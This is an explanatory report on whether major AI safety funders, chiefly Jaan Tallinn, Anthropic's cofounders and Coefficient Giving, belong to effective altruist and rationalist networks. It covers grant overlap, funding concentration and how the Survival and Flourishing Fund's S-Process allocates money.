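# Do AI safety's technology and AI-company donors belong to effective altruist networks?

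## What is effective altruism, and what would place a donor inside it?

AI safety is a field of research and policy work that tries to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm. Little of this work earns revenue, so many of the organisations doing it depend on donations. For most of the field's history, the largest donors by far have been Dustin Moskovitz, a cofounder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. They give through the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Open Philanthropy has its roots in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund whatever does the most good per dollar or per hour. Other wealthy donors now fund the same kind of work. Some share many of the movement's concerns but publicly keep their distance from it, so being inside the movement needs a careful definition.

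### Effective altruism and the rationalist community

In *Defining effective altruism*, William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the movement's originators, defines it as using evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with given resources, and then acting on the findings. He tentatively takes "the good" in an impartial and welfarist sense, so that it depends on how well individuals' lives go, with everyone's life counting equally. He wanted the definition to match what self-described effective altruists do, and to be broad enough for people with quite different moral views to accept. This breadth makes the definition hard to use for sorting donors, because a philanthropist who compares charities on results and funds the best one comes close to meeting it, even without having heard of effective altruism.

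EA is also a community. The 2026 Transformer article *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes it as both a philanthropic movement and a social and ideological one that values empiricism, impartiality and, in some cases, technocracy. Transformer is a news site whose primary funder is Coefficient Giving. The movement has its own conferences, an online forum, a public giving pledge and several advisory firms for large donors. Its members take jobs at one another's organisations, and some marry each other. Donors can be more or less involved in this community, and can gradually join or leave it without changing their grants.

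The rationalist community is older than organised EA and overlaps with it. It formed around the website LessWrong and the blog posts of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher. Its members write about how to reason well, and many worried about AI long before most philanthropists did. The encyclopedia article *Rationalist community* associates it with two San Francisco Bay Area organisations: the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning techniques, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which researches AI safety. The article also describes the community's borders as blurry.

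The rationalist and EA communities overlap. According to *I'm an EA who benefitted from rationality*, a post on the EA Forum, a quarter of respondents to LessWrong's 2024 survey identified as EAs. In the EA movement's own survey that year, 7% of respondents had learned about EA through LessWrong, more than through the charity evaluator GiveWell and the pledge organisation Giving What We Can combined. Still, most people who identify with one community do not identify with the other. A donor who came to AI safety by reading Yudkowsky therefore has a tie to the rationalists, but showing a tie to EA requires separate evidence.

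### Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures and the trouble with one big funder

Moskovitz and Tuna started their foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011 to give away his Facebook fortune. It has no staff of its own (Stanford PACS, *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*), so other people have to find and check the grants. GiveWell, which Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld had founded in 2007, took on that work in a partnership with Good Ventures that became Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy separated from GiveWell in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017), but outsiders continued to treat it and Good Ventures as one organisation. *The story behind our new name* calls this a fair assumption, given how Open Philanthropy started, and gives it as one reason for changing the name to Coefficient Giving.

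Good Ventures supplies most of the money, and Coefficient's staff provide most of the research and judgement. According to Coefficient Giving (2025), they choose causes by importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply), neglectedness (how little money it already attracts) and tractability (how much additional money would help). This is EA reasoning in practice, whatever label the staff prefer. By November 2025 they had helped Moskovitz and Tuna give away more than $4 billion across global health, farm animal welfare, AI and other causes. The AI safety grants began in 2015.

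*AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest for people who seek or give money in the field, gives rough figures for funders' AI safety grants. For 2025, it lists $400 million from Coefficient, $60 million from Longview Philanthropy, an advisory firm for large donors, and no more than $35 million from any other funder. Coefficient accounts for a little over 70% of the listed total of about $554 million. Many of these numbers are guesses from public information, some money appears in two rows, and the $400 million leaves out grants that Coefficient has not published. The expected amounts for 2026 are $1 billion from Coefficient and $350 million from Longview, and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, joins the list with $250 million. Coefficient's share would then drop to somewhat over half.

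Jack Lewars, who runs an advisory firm for major donors, compares reliance on Coefficient Giving to a monopsony, a market with one buyer. In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026), he suggests testing for over-concentration by asking whether anyone else could become a grantee's majority funder if the main funder left. He thinks that for many grantees, no one could. One programme officer, deciding under uncertainty, can then determine whether an organisation survives, and Lewars has sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient would think of a plan. Areas the funder overlooks are neglected across the field. A scandal or financial loss at the funder would also hit every grantee at once, as happened on a smaller scale in 2022 when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, along with its founder's EA-aligned foundation. Lewars acknowledges that he has an interest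 in donors going elsewhere for advice.

Open Philanthropy's staff conceded part of the case in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), published a few weeks before the organization was renamed Coefficient Giving. The paper describes their share of the field as concentrated and invites other donors to correct Open Philanthropy's blind spots. As an example, the staff say they were slow to see that advances in AI were making technical safety research more worthwhile, and were glad that a smaller multi-donor fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had been paying for some of it. They also mention that conservative policy groups might be good grantees but may not suit Good Ventures.

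Lewars considers some real arguments against having more funders. Experienced grantmakers are scarce, so new foundations may hire staff away from old ones and make worse grants for a while. If they all hire from the same pool, they may end up with the same opinions. And when several funders can each act alone, a harmful project can go ahead if only the most optimistic one supports it, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. He replies that this is a much stronger argument against a hundred independent funders than against a handful who consult each other.

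A second rich donor who shared all of Coefficient's opinions would address only some of Lewars's worries. That donor would keep a charity running if Good Ventures stopped funding it, but would not correct a blind spot the funders shared. A new donor's ties to EA therefore matter more for the field's judgement than for its solvency.

### Three sources of money outside Good Ventures

Jaan Tallinn is an Estonian programmer and investor who helped develop Skype and the file-sharing program Kazaa, according to Surf Wiki's *Jaan Tallinn*. He finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave about $35 million in 2025, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made one very large gift in 2021 to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk and funds research into it. Longterm Wiki's *Longtermist Funders*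 puts that gift at $665 million, though this aggregator is reliable for little more than the order of magnitude.

The sums at Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, are much larger and mostly still to come. The company listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven cofounders say they will give away 80% of their equity, which the Associated Press valued at $112 billion at the listing price.

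| Donor | Source of wealth | Giving vehicle | Order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | Skype, Kazaa and technology investments | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Tens of millions of dollars a year |
| Vitalik Buterin | Ethereum | Direct gift to the Future of Life Institute | Hundreds of millions, once |
| Anthropic's cofounders and early employees | Anthropic shares | Personal pledges, donor-advised funds, a company match | About a hundred billion in cofounders' promises, at the listing price |

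### Five tests of closeness

A donor can be close to EA in several senses, which people often confuse. She may share its ideas, wanting to do the most good per dollar and thinking AI is a place to do it. She may know its people, as a friend, spouse or fellow board member. Or she may follow its advice, so that EA grantmakers in effect choose where her money goes. Any of these can occur without the others. Someone can work out the ideas alone, be married to a leading EA but donate to the arts, or approve whatever a trusted adviser recommends without any interest in the philosophy. Five kinds of evidence help distinguish these senses: the donor's own affiliation, how she came to the cause, who advises her or decides for her, who receives the money, and where the wealth came from.

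Affiliation is the easiest to look up. The clearest public sign is the Giving What We Can Pledge, whose signers promise to give at least 10% of their income, for life or until they retire, to the organisations that can most effectively use it to improve others' lives. The pledge, as worded in Giving What We Can's *Pledge to give*, mentions neither AI nor the EA movement. Almost 10,000 people had taken it by the time Giving What We Can published its 2025 strategy. Giving What We Can's *Is a giving pledge legally binding?* explains that the pledge is not a contract and that a signer who can no longer keep it may resign. A signature is therefore good evidence that someone shares the ideas and is willing to do so publicly, but it doesn't show which charities they will choose.

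Self-description is a less reliable test. In *EAS2018 Subscribers and Identifiers*, an analysis of the movement's 2018 survey, the research organisation Rethink Priorities counted 2,582 respondents who called themselves effective altruists and 302 who subscribed to the ideals without the label. All of them had chosen to fill in an EA survey, so sympathisers without the label are probably more common than one in ten. One commenter on the forum version, *EA Survey Series 2018 Subscribers and Identifiers*, would refuse the label however much they gave, because the question felt like being asked whether they were a good person. Since the FTX fraud, donors also have a reputational reason to refuse it. Attendance at events is an imperfect test too. Transformer counted nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an EA conference in San Francisco in early 2026, but three were recruiters, who may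 have gone mainly to hire.

How a donor came to AI safety can show whether EA created their interest, as when an effective altruist recruited them, or whether they were already funding the cause before any contact with EA. But donors give these accounts afterwards, and people can pick up EA ideas without knowing them by that name. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's cofounders, told an audience in 2025 about a car ride with Dario Amodei, now its chief executive, when both were doctoral students. In remarks quoted by KSL, he said they talked about "thoroughly investigating what kinds of charitable causes could do the most good," which is close to MacAskill's definition of EA. The anecdote mentions no contact with the movement, and it comes from one of the two participants years later. It is evidence that the two men shared EA's ideas, but not evidence for or against any other connection to EA.

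Advice bears most directly on a donor's independence, because an adviser who draws up the shortlist makes much of the choice. By October 2025 Open Philanthropy's partnerships team was advising more than 20 individual donors to AI safety, according to Coefficient Giving. A later staff post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, refers to dozens of funders, some with billions of dollars to give. Some receive a custom menu of grants. These donors are formally separate, but one research team has vetted the options for all of them.

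A donor can take Coefficient's advice without copying its grants. Its staff refer outside donors to opportunities that Good Ventures has declined, which they estimate are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grant. A donor who accepts such a suggestion has followed an EA adviser and widened the range of work that gets funded. Other donors may want help only with setting up a foundation or with due diligence. The alternatives to Coefficient also have some ties to it. Its staff describe Longview as independent, but they gave it early operating support.

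A donor-advised fund is a charitable account to which a donor makes an irrevocable gift, then later recommends which charities should get the money. The name can be confusing because the "adviser" is the donor. Anthropic works with vendors of these accounts, including Daffy. Having such an account is a tax arrangement and is no evidence of whose opinions the holder trusts.

The origin of a donor's wealth matters because an EA connection can come before the fortune. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, so EA-linked capital helped build the company whose shares other donors are now promising to charity. New money with that history is less separate from EA than it looks. Yet investors seldom dictate what shareholders do with their private wealth. An engineer who joined for the salary and became rich benefited from the first backers' money, but may not know who they were. A fortune made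 far from EA doesn't guarantee independence either, since its owner can later hire an EA adviser.

### Measuring shared grantees

That leaves the recipients. If two funders support the same groups, they may have similar judgement or common advisers, and here one can at least count. The usual measure, which statisticians call the Jaccard index, divides the recipients the two funders have in common by all the recipients of either:

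overlap = (groups that both fund) / (groups that A or B or both fund)

Suppose funder A supports 10 groups, funder B supports 20, and 6 of those groups receive money from both. Together the funders support 10 + 20 − 6 = 24 different groups, so the overlap is 6/24 = 0.25. Six of A's ten grantees are also funded by B, which might suggest that the two funders belong to the same network.

How much six shared grantees tell us about a link between A and B depends on how many groups the funders could choose from. If the field has only 40 groups worth funding and B supports 20 of them, a funder who picked 10 at random would expect to share 10 × 20 / 40 = 5 grantees with B. That gives an overlap of 5/25 = 0.20 with no contact between the funders. A would match B on six or more groups about 36% of the time by chance, so six is weak evidence of a link. Eight or more would happen by chance only about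 3% of the time. With 400 fundable groups, the expected number of shared grantees is 0.5, and six would be remarkable.

A comparison from outside the AI field gives an example of low overlap between donors. Issa Rice, who contributes to Vipul Naik's public database of donations, posted it under the name riceissa (2017). The Arnold Foundation, a large American philanthropy, had 10 recipients in common with Open Philanthropy out of 482, an overlap of 0.02. It had none in common with most of the individual EA donors in the table.

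When funders differ in size, the index can be low even if the larger one supports all of the smaller one's recipients. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists 226 AI safety grants from Coefficient in 2025 and 89 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. If each funder's grants all went to different groups, and Coefficient supported every group that the smaller fund did, the index would still be only 89/226, or 0.39. It therefore helps to report the share of the smaller funder's recipients that the larger one also supports, which is 6 out of 10 in the worked example. Neither number accounts for dollar amounts, so a token gift counts as much as one that covers a group's whole budget.

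Money can also reach an organisation through a third party. In *Donations List Website tutorial and request for feedback*, Rice describes looking for Open Philanthropy money that reached MIRI through organisations that passed funds on or through grantees' staff who donated privately. A list of direct grants misses this money. The website's database is also incomplete because its maintainers update some donors' records irregularly and others only in part.

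Shared grantees can even result from an effort to diversify funding. Many of Open Philanthropy's top grantees wanted only a minority of their budget from any single source, and Open Philanthropy sometimes offered to match other donors' gifts one to one. Each successful match adds a shared grantee. Low overlap is also ambiguous, because two funders who agree about everything may support different grantees to avoid paying for the same work twice.

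The chance baseline takes the 40 groups as given, but Coefficient's grants may have decided which organisations survived to be among them. Coefficient has been the main funder for a decade and claims to have jumpstarted the field. Comparing a newcomer's grants with the baseline can rule out copying, but even a newcomer who chooses at random among the 40 may still be following Coefficient's earlier choices.

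### Why a small field is full of ties

Sociologists use the term homophily for the principle that contact between similar people occurs at a higher rate than contact between dissimilar people. *Birds of a Feather* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, 2001) reviews decades of evidence for it in marriage, friendship, work and advice, and separates it into two components. Baseline homophily comes from who is available, so in a town of engineers, most of an engineer's friends will be engineers. Inbreeding homophily is any similarity above that level. In one study the paper cites, American third-graders had two thirds of the cross-race friendships that chance would produce, and by middle school the figure had fallen to a tenth. Those numbers are informative because they are measured against chance, and ties between donors need the same comparison.

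Inbreeding homophily, as McPherson and colleagues use the term, can come from a preference for similar people or from meeting at a workplace or in an association. They also discuss an older distinction between status homophily, which is based on traits such as age, education and occupation, and value homophily, which is based on beliefs. Donors to AI safety are likely to show both. Many made their money in technology, and nearly all of them think that AI could go badly wrong, a belief that leads them to the same few conferences and research groups. Two such donors may have become friends because they already funded the same charity, or they may have been friends first and one persuaded the other to give. The dates of gifts and first meetings matter a good deal because a snapshot of who knows whom cannot show which came first.

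Contact with Coefficient's staff is weak evidence that a donor belongs to a clique, because hardly any serious donor could avoid it. The eleven funders in the *AI safety funder bulletin* have about 109 full-time staff working on AI safety, and 70 of them work for Coefficient. A newcomer who talked to three of these people at random would have a 96% chance of meeting at least one from Coefficient. A marriage, a long friendship or a seat on the same board is less likely to come about by chance and deserves more weight.

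A tie with an innocent explanation still has effects, though. A donor who consults Coefficient because it employs most of the specialists may get the same shortlist as one who consults it out of friendship, and a group that Coefficient has overlooked is no better off in either case.

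## How did Jaan Tallinn come to fund AI safety, and is he an effective altruist?

Jaan Tallinn grew up in Soviet Estonia, where he and two schoolmates wrote Kosmonaut, the first Estonian computer game released abroad. The three later programmed Kazaa and then Skype, which eBay bought in 2005 for $2.6 billion, according to CzechCrunch's profile of Tallinn, *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo*. GiveWell, one of the EA movement's earliest organisations, opened two years after the sale, so the movement had no part in making Skype valuable.

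### Reading Yudkowsky

In 2007 or 2008, Tallinn was still at Skype and looking for his next project when he came across Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on Overcoming Bias, a blog Yudkowsky shared with the economist Robin Hanson. Tallinn described what followed in *AI Billionaire on Existential Risk*, an April 2026 podcast interview with the physicist Stephen Hsu. He wrote a program that put the essays in chronological order, added notes on which links to follow, and cut off each comment thread where Yudkowsky stopped replying. Yudkowsky still wrote faster than Tallinn could read, so Tallinn emailed him. In March 2009 they talked for four hours in an airport restaurant in San Francisco. Tallinn had been a sceptic until then, according to *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, a 2023 Semafor profile based on an interview with him.

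The idea of recursive self-improvement, which Tallinn traces to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965, persuaded him. An AI that is good at AI research could design a better version of itself, which could design a better one still, until nobody could turn the system off. At Effective Altruism Global (2018), an EA conference in San Francisco, Tallinn said he looks for bugs in such arguments, as a programmer does in code, and gives an argument some probability if he can't find one. By then he also took seriously a slower danger, that AI systems might understand themselves too poorly to improve suddenly but still replace humans as the best planners on the planet.

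Tallinn became a major donor to Yudkowsky's organisation, MIRI, when it was still called the Singularity Institute. His gifts attracted the attention of GiveWell's Holden Karnofsky, who later cofounded Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky interviewed him about the institute, and a LessWrong post, *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn*, quotes Karnofsky's conclusions. Karnofsky appreciated Tallinn's thoughtfulness but still disagreed with the institute's approach to making AI "friendly". He thought their differences were about how to quantify uncertainty, how to act on low probabilities, and how people would use a particular sort of AI, and had little to do with computer science.

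This exchange is good evidence that Tallinn's concern about AI did not come from EA. He was already funding AI safety research when a leading figure in EA grantmaking examined the case for it and was not convinced. Tallinn's concern came from the rationalist community.

He then tried to make the subject respectable. In 2012 he founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees, and initially contributed about $200,000. In 2014 he cofounded the Future of Life Institute. Tallinn told the 2018 conference that his software career had given him a reputation he could attach to arguments that sounded strange coming from others. Price had heard the case for existential risk many times, but he wrote that he took it seriously only when someone known for practical work did.

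### What he says about effective altruism

The organisers of the 2018 conference introduced Tallinn as someone who had been an effective altruist "for many years". He did not use the label for himself in the conversation, but he was clearly comfortable there. Asked how the previous eight years had gone, he began with the growth of the EA movement. He advised people who wanted to help with AI safety to follow 80,000 Hours, an EA career-advice organisation, and said that anything he could add would be inferior. These remarks from the stage are better evidence of affiliation than attendance alone.

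Tallinn has also criticised the use of EA ideas to govern companies. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and soon had to take him back. Tallinn told a reporter that the crisis showed how fragile voluntary, EA-motivated governance was, and that the world should not rely on it. His criticism did not concern EA's views on charity, though some readers took it as a turn against the movement.

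In 2026, an interviewer on Hsu's podcast asked Tallinn whom he respected in the field. He named the forecasters behind the report *AI 2027*, which he had helped to fund, then Yudkowsky, then the heads of the leading AI companies. He also supports the team that revived LessWrong and later opened Lighthaven, a meeting place in Berkeley for people who worry about AI. His warmest remarks about EA date from 2018, and he has had ties to the rationalists both before and since.

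His giving priorities have been steady. In 2018 he ranked AI first among threats to humanity, with synthetic biology close behind. He said that engineered organisms are cheaper to use for destruction, but that people can use intelligence to control them, which may not work against AI. He gave almost entirely to nonprofits and had funded 10 to 20 organisations and projects over about ten years. He gave seed money to capable people who wanted to reduce existential risk, and more if they stayed and became productive. He called this cultivating diversity in the field. His method resembles early-stage investing more than it resembles Coefficient Giving's way of choosing causes, though both approaches lead to funding AI safety.

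Tallinn also wanted to give quickly, because he thought the human economy might well not survive the arrival of human-level AI, which would make unspent money useless. In *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* (2020), he made a public commitment to donate for 2020 to 2024. The amount due for 2024 was 20,000 times that year's lowest price of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, or $42 million (20,000 × $2,100). Tallinn (2025) reported that his donations had funded $51 million of grants in 2024, and that he had pledged at least $10 million to the next round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Unlike signers of the Giving What We Can Pledge, Tallinn tied his gifts to the price of an asset.

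His goals for the money have changed more. He and the Future of Life Institute spent years talking to legislators, but he told Hsu that this had not gone far with the current American administration. He now wants to build public demand for rules on AI. Some allies would campaign on problems that voters grasp more easily, such as lost jobs, but Tallinn thinks people should say what actually worries them.

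### Why he invested in AI companies

Tallinn was an early backer of the London AI laboratory DeepMind and sat on its board. Fortune (2020) also called him an early backer of OpenAI, but Semafor found that he had offered to pay for safety research there and never put money in. By 2023 he had invested more than $100 million in over 100 startups.

Tallinn told the Estonian business newspaper Äripäev, according to CzechCrunch, that he invests in AI companies so that he can be around and talk to the people there. He also hoped to influence who owned them, telling Semafor that he wanted "to displace money that doesn't care". If a promising company will raise a fixed sum anyway, money from a worried investor leaves less room for an indifferent one.

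Tallinn may have displaced few investors indifferent to safety when he invested in Anthropic in 2021. An unnamed source told CNBC that nobody expected the company to be profitable at the time and that venture capitalists had not yet committed to AI, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Anthropic debiutuje w czwartek na giełdzie Nasdaq*, a Polish report on the listing. If the source is right, Tallinn's money may have helped start a new competitor rather than kept careless investors out of an existing one. The investment also fits poorly with his 2018 argument that an organisation pursuing both profit and the good of the world would do neither as well as it could.

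The investment didn't give Tallinn much influence over Anthropic either. He turned down a seat on its board because he thought it would conflict with his work at the Future of Life Institute. He argued for giving a seat to Luke Muehlhauser, a former executive director of MIRI who worked at Open Philanthropy. Tallinn told Hsu that by April 2026 the company's growth had left each stakeholder with less say, and that events were hard to follow from outside the Bay Area. He had played no direct part in Anthropic's decision to delay the release of Mythos, a powerful new model.

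Critics object that someone who fears AI should not pay to build it, because each new laboratory puts more pressure on the others. Tallinn agrees with much of this. He told Semafor it was great to have a company focused on safety, but "this is proliferation". He also said that "Plan A failed", after Anthropic and other laboratories he had funded did not sign the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. Anthropic explained that it does not sign petitions.

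Tallinn's 2026 account of the AI race gives the critics more support. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's cofounder, had hoped to build a comfortable lead, then stop and use that lead to work on safety. According to Tallinn, this became impossible once OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI existed, because no company was far enough ahead. Tallinn himself had led the first large investment in Anthropic.

Tallinn rejects one version of the objection, that AI would have developed much more slowly without his money. But he concedes that the criticism is fair under functional decision theory, an account of rational choice that Yudkowsky helped to develop. Under that theory, people should choose as though they were also choosing for everyone who reasons as they do. Even if one investor's withdrawal might change little, the combined money of all safety-minded investors could speed up AI considerably. Tallinn has said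 that his policy on this point is correlated with those of the Future of Life Institute and Dustin Moskovitz, EA's largest donor.

### How large is his Anthropic stake?

Tallinn led Anthropic's Series A, its first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Several investors contributed, including Moskovitz, so Rzeczpospolita is wrong to attribute the whole sum to Tallinn. Forbes estimates, according to CzechCrunch, that he invested about $60 million through his investment company, Metaplanet, across the Series A and a $580 million round in 2022 led by FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried. If that is right, Tallinn supplied less than half of the Series A. Anthropic's value at the time is also uncertain, with published figures of $461 million and $623 million.

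Later rounds created new shares and reduced Tallinn's percentage stake, which Forbes now estimates at 1.15%. At the listing price of $83 a share, that is worth $15.6 billion, about 260 times what he invested. A 1.15% share of the $1.5 trillion headline valuation would be about $17 billion. Forbes probably used a lower share count, since the headline valuation appears to include shares Anthropic has not yet issued.

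Tallinn has not confirmed the size of the stake. It was not public in September 2025, when Äripäev's *Tehisintellekti plahvatuslik tõus võis teha Jaan Tallinnast Eesti neljanda miljardäri* (2025) speculated that he might have become Estonia's fourth billionaire. Äripäev had valued his entire wealth at €474 million a year earlier. According to the newspaper, he would say only that several funding rounds had considerably diluted Metaplanet's holding. In April 2026, Hsu asked him about an AI system's guess of $10 billion, and Tallinn neither confirmed nor corrected it.

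He cannot sell his shares yet because they are under a lock-up lasting several months, and he has not announced what he will do with the money. CzechCrunch puts his lifetime giving at around $150 million, about a hundredth of the estimated value of his stake. If he gave away a tenth of the shares at the listing price, he would donate about ten times as much as he has so far.

Tallinn's early giving came from his Skype money, which had no connection to EA. Most of his present fortune is in Anthropic, where he invested alongside Moskovitz and, a year later, Bankman-Fried, then one of EA's biggest donors. According to press reports, Tallinn had also lent about $100 million to Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, and recalled most of it in 2018. These are financial ties to people in EA, but Tallinn chose the investments and was already rich when he made them.

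### Did he meet Dario Amodei through effective altruism?

Press coverage of the listing has linked Tallinn to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, through EA. NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity* says the two men developed a close association through the EA community. Mint's *Who is Jaan Tallinn?* says only that they moved in overlapping EA circles, and Rzeczpospolita says their paths crossed in those circles. All three articles draw on the same CNBC report, so they count as one piece of evidence.

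Three years earlier, after interviewing Tallinn, Semafor reported more specifically that he met Amodei through MIRI, which belongs to the rationalist community. The same article calls both men believers in EA, but that is the reporter's description rather than theirs. Both accounts could be true if MIRI made the introduction and the men later saw each other at EA events. Semafor's account of the first meeting is better supported, so press references to an EA friendship are misleading about where the relationship began.

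### One circle or two?

People who see the rationalists and EA as a single circle can point to the same facts. Tallinn wrote in 2025 that when he became interested in AI safety, almost everyone who knew anything about it was in the Bay Area, apart from a few at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. He gives this as one reason so much of his money still goes to the United States. The field was small, and people moved easily between the two communities. Muehlhauser, for example, went from running MIRI to working at Open Philanthropy, and Tallinn still thought he represented Tallinn's worries well.

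But the two communities did not always agree. Karnofsky heard the case for the Singularity Institute from one of its main donors and rejected its way of thinking about AI. Tallinn had been involved in AI safety for about six years by the time Open Philanthropy, EA's main funder, began funding it. They came to agree largely because Open Philanthropy took up a cause he already supported.

Tallinn is thus an effective altruist in that he has taken part in the movement and endorsed its work, but he came to AI safety as a rationalist. He arrived before EA did, so his judgement in 2009 was independent of the movement's. He may still miss the same projects that EA funders miss now, because he found his collaborators in the same small field. He told Hsu that people who choose to worry about something so abstract are not typical, and that AI safety would benefit from a broader mix of people.

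## Who decides where the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money goes, and who receives it?

The Survival and Flourishing Fund runs grant rounds in which invited evaluators decide where Tallinn's money goes. The first round, in late 2019, distributed about $2 million. According to the totals in the fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, the two 2023 rounds totaled about $42 million and the 2024 rounds about $24 million. All rounds from 2019 through 2025 total roughly $146 million. Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (2026) gives a similar figure of about $150 million, for more than 300 projects.

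Tallinn also gives money outside the rounds. He reported that his donations funded $51 million of grants in 2024, more than twice what the fund's rounds distributed, though some of the difference may come from counting payments in different years. The fund also set up an Initiative Committee in 2024, whose members make grants without waiting for applications. But the fund publishes the rounds' rules, the names of most evaluators and an amount for each grantee, so the rounds are the best evidence of whose judgement Tallinn follows.

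### How the S-Process works

The fund's method is called the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". It begins with a Speculation Grant, which most recipients get within a month of approval. Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers chooses the Speculators who approve these grants, some of whom stay anonymous. According to the fund, Speculators balance its mission and Tallinn's priorities against their own reasons for thinking a project is strong.

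An applicant needs a Speculation Grant to be sure of consideration in the main round. An evaluator can add an application that lacks one, but this is rare, and over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one. (This is not the share of requests that Speculators approve.) So if no Speculator likes a group, the evaluators will probably never consider its application.

The Speculators sometimes set the final amount as well. If a Speculation Grant is larger than the evaluators' later recommendation, the group receives the larger sum. In 2025 the Secure AI Project got $520,000 this way, though the evaluators recommended $383,000.

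The organisers draw up a list of candidate evaluators, called Recommenders, with the funder and invite people from it. Each Recommender draws a curve for an application, showing how valuable the next dollar would be to the applicant. The curve normally slopes downwards, because the first dollars may keep a charity open while later ones pay for things it could do without.

Suppose a Recommender has $80,000 to place between two groups. She values the next dollar to group X at 10 when X has nothing, falling in a straight line to 0 at $100,000. For group Y the value starts at 6 and falls to 0 at $60,000. If X receives x dollars and Y receives y, the next dollar is worth

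X: 10 − x/10,000

Y: 6 − y/10,000

She gives her first $40,000 to X, because each of those dollars is worth more than 6, the value of the first dollar to Y. After that, a dollar is worth the same at either group, so she splits the remaining $40,000 evenly. X ends with $60,000 and Y with $20,000, and one more dollar would be worth 4 at either group. If those values differed, she could do better by moving money from the group with the lower value to the group with the higher one.

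When there are several Recommenders, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) explained, an algorithm has them take turns distributing some money according to their own curves. Money that a group has already received moves every Recommender further along their curve for that group. Suppose a second Recommender also has $80,000, wants to fund only X, and has the same curve for X as the first. They both give to X until it has $40,000. After that, the second keeps giving to X, so the first gives the rest of her money to Y. X ends with $100,000 and Y with $60,000. The first Recommender now gives $20,000 to X and $60,000 to Y, the reverse of what she gave alone, although her opinions haven't changed.

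Recommenders could game this system. If the first Recommender pretended not to care about X, the second would still give it $80,000, and the first would have $20,000 left for a third group. Recommenders see one another's evaluations, discuss them and revise their curves before the round closes. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI and has been a Recommender four times, thinks such tricks are possible but would be obvious to the other Recommenders. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), he credits the fund with getting people to cooperate and shutting out those who don't.

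### Where Tallinn comes in

The funder has most power in setting the Recommenders' budgets, which is where the $80,000 in the example comes from. Tallinn also draws curves, which show how much he values letting each Recommender allocate the next dollar. He gives larger budgets to Recommenders he trusts more.

He can also adjust the amounts at the end, or make grants that the process did not endorse. In 2023 he gave $1 million to Max Tegmark's research group at MIT before the round had finished, more than four times the $223,000 that the Recommenders supported. Tallinn and Tegmark had a long personal tie, having founded the Future of Life Institute together.

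Tallinn's influence starts earlier, with a written list of priorities for applicants and evaluators. *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (Shapira, 2026) summarises it. Liron Shapira, a podcast host, was a Recommender in the 2026 round and wanted his audience to apply. Tallinn's first priority is the risk that AI causes human extinction. Under it he lists restrictions, such as certifying large data centres, limiting the speed of training runs and building a global off switch. He also lists constructive projects for a world in which powerful AI arrives anyway, such as safety guarantees that people can read and check, and hardware that can shut itself down.

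Tallinn chooses a dozen people, who may disagree, and the algorithm is designed to preserve their disagreements. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), the system generally favours groups that at least one Recommender is excited about over groups that everyone finds acceptable, so an unusual project needs strong support from only one Recommender with a budget. Coefficient Giving's staff offer outside donors a very different arrangement, in which a single team of specialists vets the options.

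The drawback is the unilateralist's curse, which Jack Lewars raised as an objection to having many funders. In 2025 Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, received a recommendation of $667,000 even though at least two Recommenders publicly disendorsed it. The round partly offset this risk with a simulated thirteenth evaluator, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, which averages everyone else's curves and so directs money to groups with broad support. But it accounted for only $3.58 million of the $34.33 million recommended.

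### Who placed the money in 2025

Twelve people served as Recommenders in 2025, and nine of them agreed to be named. They worked in three tracks. The Main Track had six members, and the other two had three each. The Freedom Track was to look for ways of using AI that protect liberty and prevent concentrations of authority. The Fairness Track was to look for uses of AI that help people with little power.

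The four named members of the Main Track were Malo Bourgon, Nate Soares, Nathan Labenz and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. Bourgon and Soares run MIRI, the organisation Yudkowsky founded. Ó hÉigeartaigh was the first executive director of the Cambridge centre that Tallinn cofounded in 2012. Labenz hosts an AI podcast. Mowshowitz sat on the Freedom Track with Nell Watson, who writes about the ethics of AI. The Fairness Track consisted of the academic researchers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Bálint Gyevnár, and Irene Solaiman, who works on policy at Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models.

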